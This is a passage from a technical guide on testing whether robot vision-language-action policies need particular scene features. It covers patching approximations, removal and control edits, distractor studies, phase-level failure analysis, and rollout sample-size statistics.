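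Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later NVIDIA model. They altered instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's Long group, for example by using a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object or deleting the text. They patched the action expert layer by layer and used the flow-matching loss, which measures the error relative to the demonstrated action, as M. For a selection of layers, they also ran real activation patching. These are the correlations between the estimated and real effects:

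| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The approximation works well for GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5 it gives almost no information about which layers matter. The reported p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 pairs of effects for π0.5. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the Pearson correlation would be about −0.16 to 0.33, which excludes close agreement.

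Wulff and Cangelosi find the largest discrepancies in π0.5's early layers, where an error in the linear estimate has more layers to pass through. Reversed directions caused the worst errors. At four layers the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while the real effect was strongly negative. For the other changes, however, they report that the estimate was reasonably good in early layers and got worse later, so it is unclear how general the early-layer problem is.

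The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret. In the printed formula, an effect is negative when restoring the clean activation lowers the error. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative values in late layers as cases where the corrupted instruction may bring the network closer to the demonstrated action, which would make the effect positive under the formula.

A good result on one model does not show that the method works on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that tools designed for language models can produce plausible numbers for VLAs even when the tools' assumptions do not hold. One of these assumptions is that the network produces each output in a single pass, but π0.5 refines an action over several passes.

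Even exact activation patching does not show that the policy needs a feature in this experiment, because it tests whether the feature is sufficient. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured the error on recorded steps and ran no rollouts, so their results do not account for feedback or for how much error the task tolerates.

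## How can one test whether a feature is needed for success?

To find out whether a policy needs a feature, an experimenter has to remove it and count successes over whole rollouts. For the toy beside the plate, the procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim with its conditions and margin. "The policy needs the toy" could become "with this cup, plate, camera and lighting, and a limit of 60 seconds, taking the toy off the table lowers the success rate by more than 10 percentage points".
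2. Choose an intervention that changes the toy and as little else as possible.
3. Choose a control edit of the same kind and size that leaves the toy alone.
4. Run whole rollouts from matched starting positions in three conditions: the unchanged scene, the scene without the toy, and the scene with the control edit.
5. Record whether each attempt succeeds and, if it fails, in which phase.
6. Repeat the test with related features removed together, because each of two features that duplicate one another can look unnecessary on its own.

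The claim also needs a definition of success, since the necessity gap depends on it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found no common standard. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation.

The time limit also affects the measured success rate, as it did for the toy policy with two cameras. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) found that policies turned a mug the right way up more often on a real robot than in simulation. When the team applied the simulation's time limit to the real attempts, their success rate was similarly low.

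In simulation, an experimenter can match the starts exactly and reuse the same random noise. Matching them on a real robot takes more work. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each layout from reference photographs, matched the policies' sampling noise and rotated the order in which the policies ran. The operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy. It excluded five blocks of trials because their layouts could not be reproduced reliably. In a removal test, the operator can see that the toy is gone, but someone else can judge success from a video cropped to the cup and the plate.

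Rollouts used to choose a feature should not also be used to test it, because the largest of several measured drops in success tends to overstate the true drop by chance. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), which looks for the least communication a robot team needs, avoids this problem by making its final decision on fresh scenarios.

### Six ways to change a feature

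Each way of changing an object answers a slightly different question:

| Change | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Whether the policy succeeds without it | The emptier scene may look unfamiliar |
| Move it | Whether the arm responds to its position | The move may also make the task harder to carry out |
| Replace it | Whether the policy tells the two objects apart | The new object may draw the arm to the wrong place |
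| Hide it under or behind something | Whether the policy needs to see it | The cover is itself a new object |
| Edit it out of the camera images | Whether the policy needs to see it, with the physical scene unchanged | The edit may leave traces or artefacts |
| Mask its tokens | Whether the policy needs the information in those tokens | Other tokens may hold the same information |

Removing a distractor is the most direct way to test whether a policy needs it. Removing the object that the task is about makes success impossible, so we learn nothing about the policy from the success rate. The arm's movement can still be informative. In *LIBERO-PRO*, for example, a policy reached for a missing bottle.

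Replacing a feature, rather than removing it, can greatly overstate how much a policy needs it. *ResCue* (2026) describes policies that receive an extra image, or mask, marking the target object. The researchers kept each trained policy fixed and changed only the mask. Success was 56.5 percent with the correct mask, 46.9 percent with an empty one and 24.6 percent with a mask of the wrong object. Removing the mask lowered success by 9.6 points and replacing it lowered success by 31.9, so most of the larger drop came from the wrong information in the new mask.

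Moving an object, as in the LIBERO tests with relocated targets, shows whether the arm follows it, but one small displacement is not enough. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that take n state values, such as object positions, and output m action values. A small change Δ in the state s changes the action by approximately J(s)Δ, where J(s) is the matrix of the policy's gradients. If n is larger than m, at least n − m independent directions of change have no effect on the action in this approximation. With 20 state values and seven action values, there are at least 13 such directions.

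These directions can also differ between nearby states. In Christie and colleagues' example, a robot has to close a coffee machine that has a banana near it. Ordinary behavioural cloning can produce a policy that ignores a shift of the banana in one state and responds to it in the next. An experimenter should therefore move the object in several directions and from several starting states.

Erasing the toy from the camera images leaves the physical toy on the table, so the arm can still bump into it. This helps separate the effect of seeing the toy from the effect of touching it, but the edit has to be complete. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses an editing model that can also erase an object's shadow, reflections and glare. The study excludes scenes where the edit leaves traces of the object, such as the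 red glow of an erased car's tail light. A policy that sees such a trace could behave as if the car were still there, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the policy does not need to see cars.

The editing must also continue for the whole rollout. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) masks a camera view or blurs a block of four image patches, and measures how much π0.5's action-prediction loss rises. The paper calls this rise an estimate of the policy's dependence on that region, but it measures dependence for only one prediction, since the policy does not act on the blurred images. The paper also normalises the scores of just two sampled regions in each view, so one region can get a high relative score even if neither matters much.

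Masking tokens or other activations leaves the image intact, but the network may never have encountered masked activations in training. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The experiment used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), an imitation method that predicts action chunks from camera images and joint positions. During training, the researchers randomly switched off, on average, half of the numbers in the image features. Afterwards, they searched for the selection of numbers to keep that earned the highest reward.

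The policy succeeded in 82 percent of attempts with the best selection of features, 48 percent with a random selection, and only 2 percent with every feature switched on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full set did badly because it includes a lot of irrelevant information and the network had not trained with it. Success fell sharply even though switching on every feature removed nothing, so a sharp drop after masking does not by itself show that the masked features were necessary.

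### Controls and blinded agents

The control edit measures how much success falls just because something has changed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a policy succeeds in 90 percent of attempts in the unchanged scene, 84 percent with the control edit and 60 percent without the toy. The necessity gap is 30 points, but 6 of these also appear when the toy stays in place. The part specific to the toy is 24 points:

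specific effect = J(control edit) − J(feature removed)

If the test removes a physical object, the control could be to remove another object of similar size. Lifting the original object and putting it back checks whether the handling disturbed the scene. If the test masks tokens, the control is to mask the same number of tokens elsewhere. A control edit can also affect something the policy needs, as may have happened when Li and colleagues hid random tokens, so it is better to repeat the control at several locations.

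Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a control of a different kind in a study of a game-playing agent. In the game, CoinRun, the agent runs through randomly generated levels and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and stationary buzzsaws. They used attribution to find internal features that responded to particular hazards, then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to one kind of hazard at a time. For each version, they ran 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

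| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws lowered its overall success rate by 12.3 percentage points. It did not hit more enemies, which suggests that the edit had not damaged the network in general. Blinding it to enemies moving left had a less specific effect, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, which could explain this.

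In both cases, the edit confirmed that the agent needed the feature that attribution had identified. But making the buzzsaws invisible lowered success by 31.6 points, more than twice as much as editing the buzzsaw feature did. Hilton and colleagues infer that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The agent therefore needs to see buzzsaws more than it needs this one internal feature. Repeating the edit removed at most about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws before other abilities suffered.

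### Removing a familiar distractor

Chen and colleagues also ran a removal test on ordinary ACT. In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other arm. Every training scene also contained six irrelevant cubes with fixed colours and positions. They then tested the policy with those cubes in view and with the cubes gone, using 50 attempts for each of three training runs. They also trained policies on scenes with one to six distractor cubes in varying colours and positions:

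| Policy and test scene | Touched the red cube | Lifted it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cubes in training, cubes present | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Fixed cubes in training, cubes removed | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Varied cubes in training, no distractors present | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The necessity gap for the six cubes is 66 points, with a 95 percent interval of 58 to 74 points if the 150 attempts per condition are treated as independent. Under these conditions, the policy needed the cubes even though they are irrelevant to the task.

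The task itself does not require them, because the policy with varied training succeeded in 91 percent of attempts on an empty table.

The success rates at each stage help show where performance fell. With the cubes gone, the arm still touched the red cube in 87 percent of attempts. When it touched the cube, it went on to lift it 62 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. When it lifted the cube, it completed the transfer 43 percent of the time, down from 93 percent. The policy could evidently still find the cube roughly, but grasping and passing it require more precision than touching it.

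Chen and colleagues conclude that ACT had learned spurious correlations between the distractors and the task. But their test has no control edit, so the policy may have failed because the whole scene looked unfamiliar. Another of their results makes that explanation more plausible. They trained a policy on scenes that always had six distractors, but in varying colours and positions, so no cube could serve as a fixed landmark. It succeeded in only 34 percent of attempts on the empty table. They do not give its success rate with distractors in view, so its necessity gap is unknown.

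A control could keep the six cubes in place and either recolour them or change an equal area of the table. If success stayed high, the policy would need the cubes themselves, not just an image close to the training images. Removing the cubes one at a time and then in groups would also show whether the policy needs any one of them, which removing all six at once does not.

### Adding a new distractor

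Adding an object that was absent from training shows whether the policy is robust to the object, not whether it needs it. A policy trained on a clean table already succeeds without the new object. If its success rate falls when the object is added, the object has a negative necessity gap.

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, ran this kind of test with 6,000 simulated scenes. They placed one to twelve household objects around the target and excluded scenes where the objects covered more than half of the target or prevented a grasp. Clutter reduced average success from 71.1 to 47.0 percent for π0, from 74.3 to 48.0 percent for CogACT and from 58.7 to 24.0 percent for SpatialVLA.

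Distractors can block the arm as well as distract the policy. π0 touched a distractor in 84 percent of scenes and succeeded without contact in only 9.3 percent. About four fifths of its successes involved a collision. Collisions may explain some of the fall in success, even if the distractors did not affect which object the policy targeted. In simulation, an experimenter could separate the two effects by drawing the distractors in the camera image but letting the arm pass through them.

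Rasouli and colleagues also divided failures into three stages and found that two policies with almost the same success rate, CogACT and π0, failed for different reasons. CogACT was better at reaching the right object but often failed to grasp it, while π0 was better at grasping but failed more after the grasp. They then fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations without distractors and tested it on a real robot in 216 scenes. Adding demonstrations with distractors raised its success rate from 47 to 65 percent, which suggests that much of its weakness came from the training data.

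Where a distractor is placed also matters. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that success collapsed across models when a distractor stood where the target usually stands. According to contact records, it became much more common for the gripper to touch only the distractor, so the arm was going to the familiar place. This test also moves the target, because two objects can't occupy the same spot. Adding a condition where the target is moved and its old place is left empty would separate the effects of the two changes.

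### Finding the phase where the policy fails

*What Matters, When?*, a 2026 study of ACT, separated errors with the target object from errors with its destination. The researchers trained policies on 100 clean demonstrations of each of two simulated pick-and-place tasks. The receptacle stayed in one place in Task 1, while the positions of both the object and the receptacle varied in Task 2. The policies succeeded in 98.5 and 99.7 percent of clean test scenes.

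The researchers then added competing objects or receptacles that matched the real ones in colour, shape or neither. They measured how often the robot picked the right object, lifted it after picking it, and placed it correctly after lifting it. These are two of the results for Task 2:

| Added distractors | Picked the right object | Placed it correctly after lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 95.5% |
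| Two receptacles of the right shape | 97.5% | 33.9% |

Competing objects mainly disrupted picking, and competing receptacles disrupted placing. The policy apparently could still perform the movements but applied them to the wrong object or receptacle. However, the 95.5 percent covers only the scenes in which the robot had picked the right object, and these may have been easier than average.

With a mixture of distractors, success fell to 39.5 percent on Task 1 and 14.0 percent on Task 2, over 600 rollouts each. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 clean attempts on Task 1 and 16 of 20 on Task 2. With distractors, it failed all 20 attempts on each task. The true success rate with distractors could still be as high as 17 percent, but it is very unlikely to be close to the clean rate.

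The results suggest that the policy identified objects mainly by colour and receptacles mainly by shape, although the researchers claim this only for the items they tested. The results do not show that the policy needs the target's colour. To test that, an experimenter would repaint the target in a scene without competitors.

The researchers treat their attention maps as a diagnostic tool, not as causal evidence, so they also intervened on a modified policy that receives a small picture of its target. When they replaced this picture with one of a distractor, the robot chose the distractor in 35 to 91 percent of attempts, up from 0 to 1 percent. This shows that the picture can redirect the arm but, like the wrong masks in *ResCue*, the replacement does not measure how well the policy would do without a picture.

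A small experiment in the same study did remove a cue. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to handle medical instruments with the help of a visual cue, then tested it with and without the cue. It completed 25 of 25 attempts with the cue and 20 of 25 without it. All five failures came from two subgoals where the robot had to choose the right destination, in which it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Removing the cue made no difference in the other three subgoals. The numbers are small, but this breakdown suggests that the policy needs the cue to choose the right destination, which the overall success rate would not show.

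Recording the phase in which each attempt fails can also reveal failures that have little to do with the feature. In one simulated task, the TRI team's policy successfully turned a cup upside down in 33.5 percent of 200 attempts. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot never left its starting pose. If removing an object kept the robot from moving, the object might matter for starting the task rather than for locating the cup.

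### Keypoint weights in AFFORD2ACT

Singh, Torshizi and colleagues (2025), in *AFFORD2ACT*, tested a policy whose only input is 19 points in the camera image. Up to 15 lie on the part of an object that the robot should act on, such as a handle, and four lie on the gripper. Their method finds these points with pretrained vision models and tracks them during the rollout. The network turns each point into a vector zᵢ, gives it a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

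h = Σ wᵢ zᵢ, where the weights sum to one

The policy computes its movement from h. When Singh and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones, success fell from 92 to 52 percent. If they measured each rate with their usual 20 attempts on each of six tasks, the 95 percent interval for the fall is about 30 to 50 percentage points. The policy therefore needs its learned weighting.

A drop in success under equal weighting does not show that the policy needs any one of the points, because equal weighting removes none of them. Suppose that two points normally have a weight of 0.45 each and the other 17 share the remaining 0.1. Equal weighting gives every point about 0.053, which is much less than usual for the two favoured points but about nine times as much for each of the others. Success could fall because the policy has lost useful information, because the other points add noise,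 or both.

Singh and colleagues also calculated an effective number of keypoints:

K_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

If two points have a weight of 0.5 each and the rest have none, K_eff is 2. K_eff was well below 19 in all six tasks, so the policy concentrated its weight on a few points. But a highly weighted point may be unnecessary, because several points on a rigid handle give nearly the same information about its position, and the network mixes information between points before it weights them.

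Removing individual points would show whether this policy needs them to succeed. It is well suited to the test because its training already handled missing object points by masking them. An experimenter could mask one point at a time, then all the points on the handle, then an equal number elsewhere as a control.

Singh and colleagues' breakdown by phase shows another reason to record more than the final result. A policy that used ordinary camera images grasped the object in 24 percent of attempts but completed the final motion in 32 percent, so in some attempts it evidently made a pouring or cutting motion without holding anything.

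### How many rollouts does the test take?

The examples with invented counts below are illustrations. Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts with the toy and in 16 of 20 without it. The estimated gap is 10 percentage points, and its approximate 95 percent interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from −12 to +32 points. A method better suited to small samples gives −13 to +33. By either method, the toy could be harmful, irrelevant or very important. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of the 113 papers in the survey stated how many trials they used to measure a success rate, which readers need to calculate such an interval.

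Before starting, an experimenter can work out how many rollouts are necessary to detect a given fall. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number per condition is about:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two success rates. The number rises steeply as the fall gets smaller:

| Success with the feature | Success without it | Rollouts per condition |
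|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |
| 90% | 85% | 686 |

The TRI team ran 50 real attempts or 200 simulated ones per task, policy and condition. If the success rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the margin of error on that drop is about 14 points with 50 attempts per condition and about 7 with 200. A control edit adds a third condition, which needs the same number of attempts as each of the others.

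Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the policy can do without the feature, because a very small experiment will almost always fail to find one. If the true success rate is 90 percent in both conditions, about 142 rollouts per condition are enough for an 80 percent chance that the whole confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies below 10 points.

#### Matched pairs

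Testing the policy from the same starts with and without the feature can make the test more precise. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* runs two policies on the same scenarios and subtracts their outcomes. In a removal test, the difference for each start is +1 if the policy succeeds only with the feature, −1 if it succeeds only without it, and 0 if the result is the same, as when the start is too easy or too hard in both conditions.

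Let b be the number of pairs with a difference of +1 and c the number with −1. Over n pairs, the gap and its standard error are:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose a test has 200 pairs of trials, and the policy succeeds only with the toy in 12 pairs and only without it in 9. The success rate is then 1.5 points lower without the toy, and the interval for this fall runs from about −3 to +6 points. This rules out a 10-point fall but not a 5-point one, so the policy does not need the toy if need means a fall of at least 10 points.

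The benefit of matching depends on how often the outcomes agree. If the policy succeeded in both conditions in 170 of these pairs, its success rates would be 91 and 89.5 percent. Two separate sets of 200 attempts with the same rates would give a wider interval, from about −4 to +7 points. Even if all 200 pairs agreed, the data would still be compatible with a fall of up to 1.5 points at 95 percent confidence.

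A gap near zero can also occur when the feature matters in some scenes. Rasouli and colleagues found that CogACT shared only about 45 percent of its successes with π0, although their average success rates were almost equal. Similarly, the toy might help from some starting positions and hinder from others. An experimenter can check by repeating the starts where the outcomes differed. If the policy keeps doing better in the same condition from the same start, the difference is not due to chance.

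#### Stopping early and training again

If an experimenter checks an ordinary confidence interval after every few rollouts and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, false positives become too common. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses statistical tests that remain valid when the experimenter stops early, and reports needing up to 70 percent fewer rollouts than standard methods.

The study also found that scores for partial progress distinguish policies faster than counts of success and failure do. But these scores can't fully replace success counts in testing whether a feature is needed, because removing the toy might make the arm less likely to reach an early milestone on time without making it less likely to finish the task.

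More rollouts of one trained policy also provide no information about other training runs. The TRI team notes that its intervals apply to each trained policy and do not include the randomness of training. An experimenter has to train several policies in the same way and compare their gaps before claiming that policies trained that way need the toy.

### What each result permits one to conclude

In this table, the interval is the 95 percent interval for the necessity gap. All the conclusions apply only under the tested conditions.

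| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The feature has a high attribution score | The feature is worth testing |
| Changing the feature changes the action, with no rollouts | The action depends on the feature in the tested images |
| The whole interval lies above the margin, and the control edit has little effect | The policy needs the feature |
| Removal and the control edit lower success equally | The policy is sensitive to edits of this kind, and a need specific to the feature remains unproven |
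| The whole interval lies below the margin, and the policy often succeeds with the feature | The policy does not need the feature by that margin while everything else stays in place |
| The interval contains the margin | The test does not settle whether the policy needs the feature |
| The whole interval lies below zero | The feature lowers the success rate |
| Removing either of two features has little effect, but removing both lowers success by more than the margin | The policy needs at least one of the two |
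| A new distractor lowers success | The policy is not robust to that distractor |
| A policy trained without the feature succeeds | A robot can learn the task without the feature, though the original policy may still need it |
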